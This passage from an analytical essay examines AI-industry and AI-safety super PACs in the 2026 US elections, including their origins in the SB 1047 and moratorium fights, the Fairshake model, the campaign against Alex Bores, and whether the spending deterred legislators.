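Meta set up its own super PAC, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, in the same week. TechBriefly (2025) reported that the company planned to spend tens of millions of dollars on candidates for state office. In Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*, a spokesperson warned that "Sacramento's regulatory environment could stifle innovation." Meta also lists a second organization for state elections, the American Technology Excellence Project.

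Meta had opposed SB 1047 in writing but did not cite it as the reason for the super PAC. The company complained about California's 2025 bills, more than 50 of which dealt with AI, and it had lobbied against SB 53 that year. The super PAC's platform also included letting parents make decisions about their children's online safety, a subject Meta and legislators had long disputed. Meta could still learn from SB 1047 that the governor's race mattered. Newsom had killed the bill with a veto, and he could not run again in 2026, so Californians would choose who would decide on the next one.

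### What the dates can settle

| Event | Date | Days before Leading the Future's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | 29 September 2024 | 330 |
| Election in which Fairshake spent heavily | 5 November 2024 | 293 |
| Senate removes the moratorium | 1 July 2025 | 55 |
| Andreessen and Horowitz each give $12.5 million | 22 August 2025 | 3 |

The eleven months between the veto and the launch are evidence against SB 1047 as the immediate cause, but weaker evidence than they seem. A super PAC founded in October 2024 would have had little time to affect that year's election, and the next federal elections were two years away. August 2025 was about fourteen months before the midterms, a sensible time to start raising money for them regardless of what had happened in California or Congress.

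The donors also pursued other political goals between the SB 1047 fight and the creation of the super PACs. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a study by a group that wants tighter campaign finance laws, traces the industry's heavy political spending to late 2024, when companies and executives gave money to win over the incoming Trump administration. According to the study, they turned to Congress after this succeeded.

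The timing, eight weeks after the Senate vote, fits the moratorium explanation much better but does not prove it. The Wall Street Journal reported that a16z's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, had taken part in early conversations with Brockman and OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane. The passage, as quoted in Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete, dates the talks only to "earlier in the year." If they began in the spring, while the moratorium was still under consideration, its defeat may have made the project larger or more urgent without starting it.

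### Donors from the SB 1047 fight

The most direct support for the SB 1047 explanation comes from Adam Kovacevich, founder of Chamber of Progress, the first trade group to organize against the bill. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) dates AI companies' serious involvement in elections to SB 1047 and reports Kovacevich's view that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's growing role in AI legislation. Without Anthropic's efforts to advance state laws, he said, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily."

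The dates are a problem for Kovacevich's account. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, after Leading the Future had launched. Before then, its best-known interventions were its cautious letter about SB 1047 and its chief executive's public opposition to the moratorium. Kovacevich was also speaking in June 2026, after Anthropic had become the main corporate donor on the other side. He may be right that the two companies' rivalry mattered to Brockman, but his account fits the moratorium fight at least as well as the California one.

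Several donors did take part in both fights.

| Person or company | In 2024 | In 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen and Horowitz | Their firm campaigned against SB 1047 | Gave Leading the Future $25 million each |
| Ron Conway | Took part in the campaign against the bill | Gave Leading the Future $500,000 |
| OpenAI | Opposed the bill in a letter | Its president and his wife gave $25 million; the company says it gave nothing |
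| Meta | Opposed the bill in a letter | Created its own committees for state races |
| Google and Y Combinator | Opposed the bill | Not among the supporters named at the launch |

*AI embraces crypto's dirty politics*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reported Conway's role in 2024 and argued that the network's partners already had a record of misleading campaigning. Conway is an odd case because he owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and his $500,000 is a small share of the total.

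People who fought SB 1047 later paid for a super PAC, but a16z had announced in December 2023, before the bill existed, that it would fund candidates. The super PAC's consultants, Vlasto and Moffatt, came from outside the California campaign. Vlasto came from Fairshake, and Moffatt had worked on a misleading campaign for Meta against TikTok, according to Transformer. Y Combinator, which had rallied startups against the bill in 2024, did not take part in the launch. If the fight over SB 1047 had left behind a working organization, the new network would probably have used more of it.

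The people behind the network gave other reasons at the time. Vlasto and Moffatt said "a vast force" wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation," and called their network the "counterforce." McCune wrote on X about economic strength and national security. According to Gizmodo, Brockman later told WIRED that he was spending more on politics because public opinion was turning against AI.

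Their silence about SB 1047 is not conclusive, since a group that wants to look like a counterforce has little reason to advertise a fight its founders won. But opponents had defeated the bill at fairly low cost, which gave them less reason to build something new than the 99 to 1 defeat did.

SB 1047's indirect influence is easier to see. The network's founders planned super PACs for state as well as federal elections, so Congress was not their only concern. The state bills that most threatened frontier developers in August 2025 were SB 53 and the RAISE Act, both of which descended from SB 1047. a16z was also backing the American Innovators Network, which reportedly planned to spend at least six figures opposing AI regulation in New York.

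### The lesson of the moratorium

A few weeks after the launch, McCune said on the a16z podcast that the lack of organization among the moratorium's supporters had been an eye-opening moment. He said they had spent the months after its defeat working out how to be in a better position next time.

He listed three things to do. The first was to explain proposals in public, through articles and podcasts, so opponents could not define them. The second was to get companies of different sizes to agree, which he thought they had now done. The third, and probably the most important, was to have the right tools for "political advocacy," which he said was "part of the reason" a16z had announced its donation to Leading the Future.

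This is the best evidence for any of the explanations, because it comes from an officer of the firm whose founders provided more than 60 percent of the money, he connected a particular event to a particular gift, and he spoke soon after the event. He had an interest in describing the industry as disorganized, but he could have made the same appeal by pointing to California.

Perault recalled that large companies once wanted licensing while startups feared it, and that both later supported federal preemption. a16z and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 separately in 2024, then formed a closer alliance around preemption in 2025. Build American AI's first big campaign was a $10 million push for preemption that fall.

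The moratorium's defeat explains the urgency and a16z's donation, but it explains Brockman's less well. He described a wider worry about public opinion, which a better-organized lobby in Congress would not have solved. McCune's lesson also doesn't explain why the industry created a super PAC instead of hiring more lobbyists or forming a trade association. The donors chose a super PAC largely because one had just worked for them.

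### The Fairshake method

Crypto investors had shown in 2024 how a single industry could change Congress's behavior. The crypto super PAC Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $135 million on that year's elections. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Andreessen personally gave Fairshake between $40 million and $50 million, and Horowitz gave about $40 million. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, supports AI safety rules and was asking readers to help oppose the new AI super PAC network.

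Fairshake's donors wanted light regulation of crypto, but few voters had strong feelings about the subject, so Fairshake's ads rarely mentioned it. They attacked or praised candidates on whatever mattered most to voters. One ad called a candidate a "liar" and a "bully." The ads against Katie Porter in California's 2024 Senate primary attacked her treatment of her staff. An employee of Coinbase, a crypto exchange and major donor, told the New Yorker that the purpose was to hit politicians "where they are most sensitive—reelection."

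The threat of super PAC spending works mainly on politicians who never face an ad. Suppose a member of Congress leans toward supporting a new rule but sees a one-in-twenty chance that a super PAC will respond by spending $10 million against them. Losing the seat would end the member's career, while voting for the rule would win very few new supporters. Many members in that position will quietly vote no or ask for a weaker bill. The super PAC has spent nothing on them and can use the same money to frighten hundreds of others.

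To make the threat credible, the donors announce a large sum early and spend some of it against a conspicuous opponent. They also need to offer a reward. Fairshake gave to friendly candidates in both parties, including many who were likely to win anyway. Alexander argues that safe incumbents care because politicians never quite believe they are safe, and that politicians are more likely to listen to donors. Kovacevich similarly described the AI super PACs as partly about "sending a signal to other politicians."

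The evidence that Fairshake's method works is weaker than the method's reputation suggests. Its favored candidates won about 85 percent of their primaries, but a committee that backs strong incumbents should win most of the time. Porter finished third, and she might have lost to Adam Schiff even without the crypto money spent against her. In July 2025, Congress passed a major law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, though Trump's support for the industry was probably at least as important as Fairshake's threats. Still, donors who had backed both causes could compare that law with the Senate's decision the same month to drop the moratorium.

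Leading the Future copied much of this. It used the same strategist and leading donors, and divided its committees by party in the same way. The ads also look alike. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a Bellingcat analysis of more than 300 online video campaigns, describes a Think Big ad that praises a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA." Another ad funded by an AI super PAC promotes a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior." Separate committees allow such opposite messages to run under different names.

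Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, published a report on crypto's political spending in August 2024 and later predicted that other industries would copy it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) describes a new type of super PAC modeled on Fairshake, and Public Citizen's study of these PACs covers sports betting as well as AI and crypto. Sports betting companies were not reacting to SB 1047, which suggests that some AI super PAC would probably have appeared before the 2026 midterms even if Wiener had never introduced the bill.

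Fairshake's example explains the network's form, size, staff and split by party, but not what the donors wanted from AI policy. Donors would put $100 million into preventing regulation only if they feared it, and the state bills and the failed moratorium gave them reason to. Fairshake's method also depends on voters not caring much about the issue. Brockman thought voters were already turning against AI, which may be why the network departed from Fairshake's model by also spending money on ads about AI itself.

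### Chris Lehane's disputed role

Lehane links the two campaigns, but people disagree about how much he did in the second. He was behind much of Coinbase's political work before he led global affairs at OpenAI. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed, says Lehane effectively created Fairshake and still sits on Coinbase's board. Lehane also wrote OpenAI's March 2025 request for federal preemption, so he connects Fairshake's method to the policy that a16z and OpenAI wanted from Congress.

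By May 2026, OpenAI employees were pressing him to explain the company's relationship with Leading the Future. On 1 June, OpenAI said that it had never donated to a super PAC and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. It added that it did not direct the network's activities or "have visibility into their operations." A spokesperson said the founders had consulted Lehane when setting up the network but that he had no current involvement.

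Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* gives reasons to doubt that OpenAI and Leading the Future were so separate. People in AI policy circles believe that Lehane chose Vlasto to help lead the network, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied it when asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in a text message that he had four funders and "OpenAI is just one of them." He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say." Leading the Future's spokesperson replied that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto made all the decisions.

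Leamer may have been using the company's name as shorthand for its president. He also said that Leading the Future funded his group, so the Brockmans' money could have reached it without a direct gift from them or OpenAI. In that case, the company's denials would be accurate, but it would still have a good deal of influence. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, calls the network Lehane's "brainchild," but the public record supports only the claim that he helped start it.

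The legal distinction may not matter much in Washington. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist quoted in Obsolete, said congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe Leading the Future's position. This makes a threat more effective, because the donors' company gets some of the benefit while its staff can truthfully deny that the company gave the money.

The network's policies have also moved with OpenAI's. After OpenAI endorsed SB 315, a frontier model bill in Illinois, Build American AI endorsed it too. Leading the Future then endorsed the RAISE Act, after spending millions against the congressional candidate who had sponsored it. The American Innovators Network, which a16z backs, opposed both measures. The two main sources of money therefore disagreed about the state laws that SB 1047 inspired, although the super PACs kept helping candidates who opposed strict regulation.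 A shared wish for uniform rules could have produced that disagreement, since OpenAI came to see these state laws as a model for a federal one, but a shared grievance over SB 1047 would not have.

### Public First's answer

Supporters of AI regulation began organizing their own election funding within three months of Leading the Future's launch. In November 2025, former Representatives Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, announced Public First. AI safety activists, Anthropic employees and donors loosely tied to effective altruism had already been discussing how to counter Leading the Future, according to Gizmodo's *There's an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C.* Carson hoped to raise about $50 million at first and eventually match the other side's $100 million.

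Public First resembles its rival in structure. A nonprofit, Public First Action, is tied to three super PACs, one of them bipartisan and another, Defending Our Values, aimed at Republicans. Anthropic (2026) gave the nonprofit $20 million in February, explaining that "vast resources" had gone to opposing groups. Among other policies, it wanted the group to support transparency rules for frontier models and oppose preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July and said that neither gift could be used to influence elections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network.

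Money that Anthropic restricts to education still frees other donations for elections. Those other donors are mostly unknown. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and only $20 million of that came from Anthropic. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only donor the group had disclosed as of April. Public First Action campaigns for transparency in AI but was keeping most of its own funding private, as Build American AI does. Critics also suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would help its business.

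Supporters did not think they had to match Leading the Future dollar for dollar. In *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, the blogger danieleth argued that the first money spent in a primary achieves more than later money because it makes a candidate known. He also pointed out that polls showed voters favored regulation. Politicians have a hard choice when rich donors oppose what voters want, but when there are rich donors on both sides, the voters' preference can decide it. He thought even the fight between the super PACs would help, because publicity would make people care more about AI, and Fairshake's method works best when they don't.

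Alexander blamed the movement's slow start partly on FTX, the crypto exchange whose staff and allies had led its earlier political efforts. FTX's collapse in 2022 ended those efforts and made later ones harder. He calculated that a thousand effective altruists could give candidates $7 million if each donated the $7,000 legal maximum. Candidates value these donations more than super PAC money because they control how to spend them.

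The groups that lost the SB 1047 fight did not build an election fund after the veto. Their allies did so only after opponents of regulation had built one, and Carson and Stewart presented Public First as a response to it. Public First Action's organizers also credited anger at the industry's super PACs for a late surge of donations, $20 million in ten days in June 2026. Kovacevich described their message to politicians as a promise to help anyone who leads on AI regulation. Fairshake's method depends on legislators' fear of attack ads, and a legislator who expects $10 million in such ads has less to fear if someone else will pay for a reply.

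## Whom did the super PACs target, and did their spending work?

Leading the Future spent money against only one candidate in the 2026 elections, Alex Bores, the Democratic assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's frontier model law. Citation Needed counts $37.6 million in spending by the network across 50 races, of which $8.2 million went against Bores and the rest supported other candidates.

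The network spent nothing to defeat Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and was running for Congress in the same year. If the donors wanted to punish people who write frontier model laws, he was just as obvious a target.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, a former engineer at the data analysis company Palantir, was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The seat is safely Democratic, so the primary would effectively decide the winner. Bellan (2025), in *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, reported on 17 November 2025 that Leading the Future had chosen him as its first target. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored, in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December. An attack on him in November could therefore also serve as a warning to her and to legislators in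 other states.

*The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) reports that before the ads appeared, Bores guessed that the network's attacks would have little to do with AI policy. Fairshake had worked that way in 2024, and Leading the Future did the same in Texas. Its Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, who won his party's nomination for a House seat, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). The ad never mentioned AI explicitly, and came closest when it praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China."

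By 19 February the network had spent $1.1 million on television ads and messages against Bores, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Public First's Democratic arm, the Jobs and Democracy PAC, entered the race that week with $450,000 in his support and went on to spend far more than his attackers. The *Jobs and Democracy PAC* page in Transformer's campaign finance tracker puts the PAC's spending on Bores at $15 million. Including two smaller committees, AI groups spent nearly $19 million to help him, Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported.

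His main opponent, Assemblyman Micah Lasher, also had help from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, who contributed $10 million, according to Rogelberg. Bloomberg's money and the attack ads together came to about $18 million, so spending on the two sides was roughly equal.

Lasher won on 23 June with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores finished about 5,000 votes behind. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you." Leading the Future had spent $8.2 million in a race where the likely alternative to Bores, the bill's sponsor, was one of its co-sponsors. The spending makes much more sense as a threat to other legislators than as an attempt to get a friendlier vote in Congress. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress also saw it as a threat,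 telling Rogelberg the network's message was that anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input would become a target.

Molly White, the independent researcher who runs Citation Needed, also saw corporate rivalry, telling Michigan Public in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic." Her description fits the size of the fight better than how it began, because Leading the Future targeted Bores before Public First had spent anything on him.

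### Why Bores lost

People on both sides had reasons to deny that the attack ads beat Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that a backlash against the network had brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Calvin also pointed out that the network did not celebrate the result, which he took as a sign that it knew it had not caused the loss.

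Calvin's account leaves out the $15 million from Public First. That much advertising would have made Bores, a little-known assemblyman, familiar to voters even if nobody had resented the attacks on him. The effects of the advertising and the resentment are hard to separate, since Public First might not have spent so much on Bores if Leading the Future had not singled him out.

The simplest explanation is that Lasher was the favorite. Rogelberg reported that observers expected him to win, and voters who cared about AI could choose between two supporters of the same law. But the margin was only 5,000 votes, and $8.2 million of attacks could have swayed that many voters. If neither network had entered the race, Bores would probably have lost by more.

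Leading the Future's co-leader, Josh Vlasto, did not claim credit when Axios asked about the result. He said the network would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails." Brad Carson of Public First told The Information that the result was a "tactical defeat." In a news article that Encode AI reposted, he also called it a "strategic victory" because it had shown how much money AI safety supporters could raise. He claimed that pressure from his super PACs had made OpenAI distance itself from Leading the Future, but OpenAI's employees had also been pressing the company about the network, so Carson can claim only part of the credit.

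Kovacevich thought neither network got what it wanted. Leading the Future did not keep a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat, and Public First could not say it had elected a champion.

### Scott Wiener's race

Wiener ran for the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up. His platform promised to extend the AI safety rules he had passed in California to the whole country (Mission Local, 2026). The race gave anyone in the industry who held a grudge over SB 1047 a clear chance to retaliate.

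The Intercept (2026) reported that a super PAC called Abundant Future was backing Wiener, the author of SB 1047, for Congress. Its donors included Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire, and Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator. Tan gave money even though Y Combinator had rallied startups against SB 1047. The Intercept connected the two donors to Wiener's opposition to new taxes on the wealthy, and Tan may also have preferred him to his rivals.

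Money from the AI networks is harder to trace. Saikat Chakrabarti, a wealthy former tech worker running against Wiener, accused an AI super PAC of funding Wiener as a reward for weakening California's rules after meeting with lobbyists, according to New India Abroad. The Information reported in June that Public First had given money to support Wiener. However, he is not on Transformer's list, updated in December, of candidates that Public First's Democratic arm spent money on. He is also not among the eight largest recipients listed in Citation Needed's *Public First*, which covers the whole network. Any support from Public First must have been fairly small or have gone through another channel.

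Pelosi endorsed Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor, who faced Wiener in November. CBS News called the race for Wiener (*San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Chan conceded the day after the election, when Wiener led by 55.5 percent to 44.5 (Zhou and Rivano Barros, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*, 2026).

Leading the Future may have ignored Wiener because his main rivals had also called for AI regulation. But Lasher, Bores's rival in New York, had done so too, and the network still attacked Bores. Wiener was also better known than Bores, which made it harder for attack ads to shape voters' opinions of him, and the network had already seen its attacks make Bores famous. None of these explanations depends on SB 1047. If revenge for that bill had been a strong motive, the donors would probably have spent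 some money against Wiener, who wrote it.

A general dislike of state AI rules doesn't fit the choice of targets any better. Manny Rutinel, who wrote a Colorado AI bill, also ran for Congress, and Leading the Future did not spend against him. The network even supported some Democrats who favored AI rules, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026), and its main goal was to elect people in both parties who wanted a single federal policy. Timing fits the choice of Bores best, since he had just got a frontier model bill through the legislature of a large state and the governor had not yet signed it. With only one target, though, any explanation is tentative.

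### Where the rest of the money went

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, and Sledge found that $21.3 million of it, or 42 percent, went to the fight over Bores. When he published his analysis five days before the vote, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. This excludes state races. Meta was spending tens of millions of dollars on legislative races in Texas and Illinois, where it plans data centers. The breakdown below comes from Citation Needed, which updated its figures for Leading the Future in December and for Public First in October.

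| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | $6.5 million |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.6 million | $15.6 million |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2 million, all against Bores | None |
| Opposing Republicans | None | $0.8 million |
| Number of races | 50 | 14 |

Public First looks like the Democratic network of the two only because of one race. Without the $13.2 million that Citation Needed had recorded for Bores by then, it had spent $2.4 million supporting Democrats and $6.5 million supporting Republicans. Later data are similar. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* puts the total for Public First's Republican arm at $7.9 million by 1 December, while its Democratic arm had spent about $3.5 million on races other than Bores's. Outside Manhattan, both networks mostly backed Republicans in a year when Democrats won both chambers of Congress.

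Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan's summary of WIRED's reporting. It finished with just over $20 million unspent. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." In his view, the networks avoided close races because their help had become a liability.

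A more ordinary explanation may be that the networks always planned to do most of their spending by the summer. In a safe seat the primary usually decides who goes to Congress, and $1 million goes further in a primary than in a Senate race that both parties are paying for. But Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at midyear, when Axios expected the biggest spending to come later. Leaving $20 million unspent in an election that decided control of Congress looks like reluctance, unless the donors were saving it for the next fight over federal rules.

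### Safe winners and win rates

Both networks did very well in the primaries, judged by the share of their candidates who won. In July, a CNBC article posted on Rep. Ted Lieu's website reported that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won. Two had not yet faced voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois had lost. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

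These records are weak evidence of influence because the networks could choose candidates who were likely to win anyway. Rogelberg reports Kovacevich's view that AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who rarely lose. Leading the Future spent $1.1 million supporting Ritchie Torres, a Democratic incumbent in a solidly Democratic New York district. The network could also pick favorites in races without an incumbent. Fox News reported that it planned to spend $1.5 million in three reliably Republican districts, and that Donald Trump had already endorsed two of the three candidates.

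The crypto industry provides an example of this distortion. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) examined a claim by Fairshake's spokesman that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of the network's money went to candidates who lost.

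Backing safe winners may still buy access to them, but it doesn't show that a network can decide elections or frighten anyone.

### The contested seats, without crypto

The most quoted analysis of the midterms combines crypto and AI spending. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found the morning after the election that the side backed by the two industries' super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

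Most of that was crypto money. The Ohio Senate race alone accounted for more than $64 million, all from crypto donors, who failed to stop Sherrod Brown's return. Crypto also supplied all the super PAC money in two other losing races, for the Senate in Texas and a House seat in Wisconsin. The remaining nine races had some AI money, and the table shows only the AI money.

| Race | AI money | Source | Did the AI group's side win? |
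|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future | No |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | No |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Public First | No |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | No |
| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | No |
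| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | No |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | Leading the Future | No |
| | $612,000 against Buckhout | Guardrails Alliance | Yes |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Public First | Yes |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Public First | Yes |
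| | $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D), in the primary | You Can Push Back | Yes |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and the Guardrails Alliance describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger AI rules. You Can Push Back is a super PAC that Larsen funds to campaign mainly on AI regulation. AI groups spent only about $7 million of the $74.7 million spent on losing candidates, more than half of it in South Carolina. Leading the Future lost both of its races on this list.

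Combining AI and crypto spending had already caused confusion in March. Brown (2026), in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*, concluded that the two industries mostly lost. But it was crypto committees that spent $10.3 million opposing Juliana Stratton for the Senate and $2.5 million opposing La Shawn Ford for the House, both of whom won their primaries. Leading the Future spent the most in Illinois on Jackson, who lost with $1.4 million in support, and Melissa Bean, who won with $1.1 million.

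### A Democratic wave and data centers

Republicans lost eight of the nine races in the table, including the Alabama race, where the AI money on their side came from Public First. A candidate's party therefore predicts these results better than which AI network backed or opposed the candidate. Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, calculates that the country voted a little over four points more Democratic than public polls had suggested. Donors who relied on those polls would have overrated Republicans in close races, regardless of their views on AI.

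South Carolina offers the strongest evidence that AI itself hurt a candidate. Annie Andrews, the Democrat, called Graham "Data Center Darline." Some of Graham's support came from Building the Future, Leading the Future's super PAC for supporters of data centers, which tied her to the issue Andrews was attacking her on. Citation Needed puts the network's total spending on Graham at $5.2 million, more than on any other candidate it supported. But Democrats also won Senate races in Kansas and Iowa, where AI groups spent little, so Graham might have lost even without the network's spending.

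Voters did have strong views about data centers, which they rejected the same day in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits this anger with helping Democrats. But opposition to a data center often has little to do with whether frontier models are safe. The ballot measures are evidence that legislators can lose votes locally by siding with the industry, but much weaker evidence of how voters would respond to a bill on catastrophic risk.

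Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," Stan reports. That is a generous reading, because most of the Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. Public First's largest investment had failed in June, and its candidate in Alabama was among those who lost in November.

### Did the threat work?

A super PAC can lose races and still succeed if its threats persuade legislators to leave AI alone. In *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, Piper (2026) argued that Leading the Future could not do this because Americans were beginning to care intensely about AI, whereas few voters had cared about crypto. An attack from the AI industry could therefore become a reason to vote for the candidate it targeted.

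Piper published this on 22 June, a day before Bores lost, so her confidence looks premature on that point. Polls also give mixed support to her claim about how much voters care. In March, an NBC News poll found that 57 percent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But when Blue Rose Research surveyed more than 6,000 people, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen faster than any other. Kovacevich doubted that it was a top priority for voters. Piper's argument may depend only on the first finding. If most voters already distrust AI, a candidate can use the industry's money against it even if voters don't rank the issue highly, as Andrews did in South Carolina.

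Several politicians who had promoted AI rules were not deterred. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, kept campaigning on AI safety after the White House pressed him to drop a transparency bill. He made AI super PACs and wealthy tech donors an issue in his state Senate race, which he won. Rutinel unseated a Republican incumbent in Colorado and will enter Congress in January alongside Wiener. Lasher pledged to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores.

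These cases make it hard to argue that promoting AI rules ends careers, but they are a biased sample. Politicians who defy a threat tend to say so in public because defiance helps them. If a legislator read about Bores and decided not to introduce a bill, election results and campaign finance filings would not show it. Testing for deterrence would require comparing how many legislators sponsored frontier model bills before and after November 2025, or asking staff why legislators held back.

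Bores's race changed what legislators can expect if they defy the industry. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing a bill's sponsor, and other AI groups spent more than twice that to help him. Future targets may not be able to count on such help, because Public First's two partisan arms spent 57 percent of their money on a single candidate, and Kovacevich found it "hard to see another battle like this particular one on the horizon."

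### Publicity the donors did not want

Leading the Future's most visible effect was to make Bores and AI regulation better known. The Information described the primary as a race that should have been sleepy but became national news because of the network's interest. Cooper Teboe, a Democratic strategist who works with two members of Congress from California, told the outlet that a candidate's position on AI was now "a litmus test." Bores said afterward that the race had moved what people saw as a minor issue to the forefront of politics.

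All three had reasons to think the race mattered. Reporters had covered it for months, strategists sell advice about issues like this one, and Bores had just lost. The super PACs clearly raised AI's profile in Manhattan and among people who follow politics closely. Elsewhere, data centers and fears about jobs probably did more to raise it, and would have done so without any super PAC.

The publicity was still bad for donors whose method relied on voters not paying attention. In October, before the general election, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

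## Did the SB 1047 fight cost AI safety supporters politically?

In the SB 1047 fight, AI safety supporters may have lost allies and arguments that they had before 2024. The policy analyst Anton Leicht made that case soon after the veto in *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto*, an essay meant to help the bill's side limit the damage. Leading the Future's poor results in 2026 don't show that the fight was harmless to AI safety supporters.

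### Leicht's case

Before SB 1047, Leicht wrote, people could present safety rules as a common-sense precaution that would do no harm if the risks turned out not to be real. Even the heads of the large AI companies said they wanted some rules, so a politician who usually opposed regulation could back one without expecting a long fight. Leicht thought this might explain why some Republican senators and British and German conservatives had supported safety rules. After the California fight, any politician who proposed such a rule could expect organized opposition, some of it from their own side.

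Leicht also thought that 2024 was the easiest year safety supporters would ever have. They were well organized and their opponents were not, so they could hope to pass a law before many people noticed it. He expected the opponents to be ready early next time and to already see the best-known safety supporters as villains. He also expected similar divisions in other countries, because many of the same organizations and experts take part in debates there.

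The veto itself also had costs. If even California worried about what a safety bill would do to its economy, poorer places could say that they couldn't afford one. California has a reputation abroad for regulating eagerly and understanding AI, so its veto might persuade politicians who knew less about AI that the case for safety rules was weak. Leicht pointed out that the bill's supporters had made this worse by insisting that it required very little.

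Foreign governments would also need California's help to enforce strict rules, since most of the important developers are based there. Leicht thought they would now doubt that they could get that help. Because Newsom had criticized the bill for singling out the largest and most expensive models, opponents of the next bill could quote him against any computing threshold. Supporters usually defend these thresholds by saying that nobody has a better measure, but that argument doesn't help much against a skeptic who would be happy with no law at all.

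Most of these costs depended on Newsom's decision. If he had signed the bill, California would have been an example to copy and a partner in enforcement. Leicht acknowledged that opposing sides would have formed either way, but the veto left safety supporters with "all the harms of a polarised debate and still no law." The bill was a gamble, and its failure doesn't prove that the gamble was a bad one. For much the same reason, Leicht declined to call the strategy mistaken. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that October that prediction markets still gave it a 33 percent chance on the day before the veto.

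In November 2025, Leicht still traced the alliances in AI policy to the SB 1047 debate. But he described the debate as formative for both sides, because the safety movement had also used it to recruit lawmakers and other allies.

### Was there a consensus to lose?

Leicht allowed that the common-sense pitch may have been "a political illusion to begin with," though a useful one. The companies' conduct is good evidence that it was. *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, a Transformer editorial defending the bill, pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Meta had promised the White House and other governments that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities. All three then opposed a bill that would have made testing compulsory. They could reasonably answer that SB 1047's penalties and audits went well beyond their promises, but that only confirms that the consensus had never extended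 beyond promises to a law.

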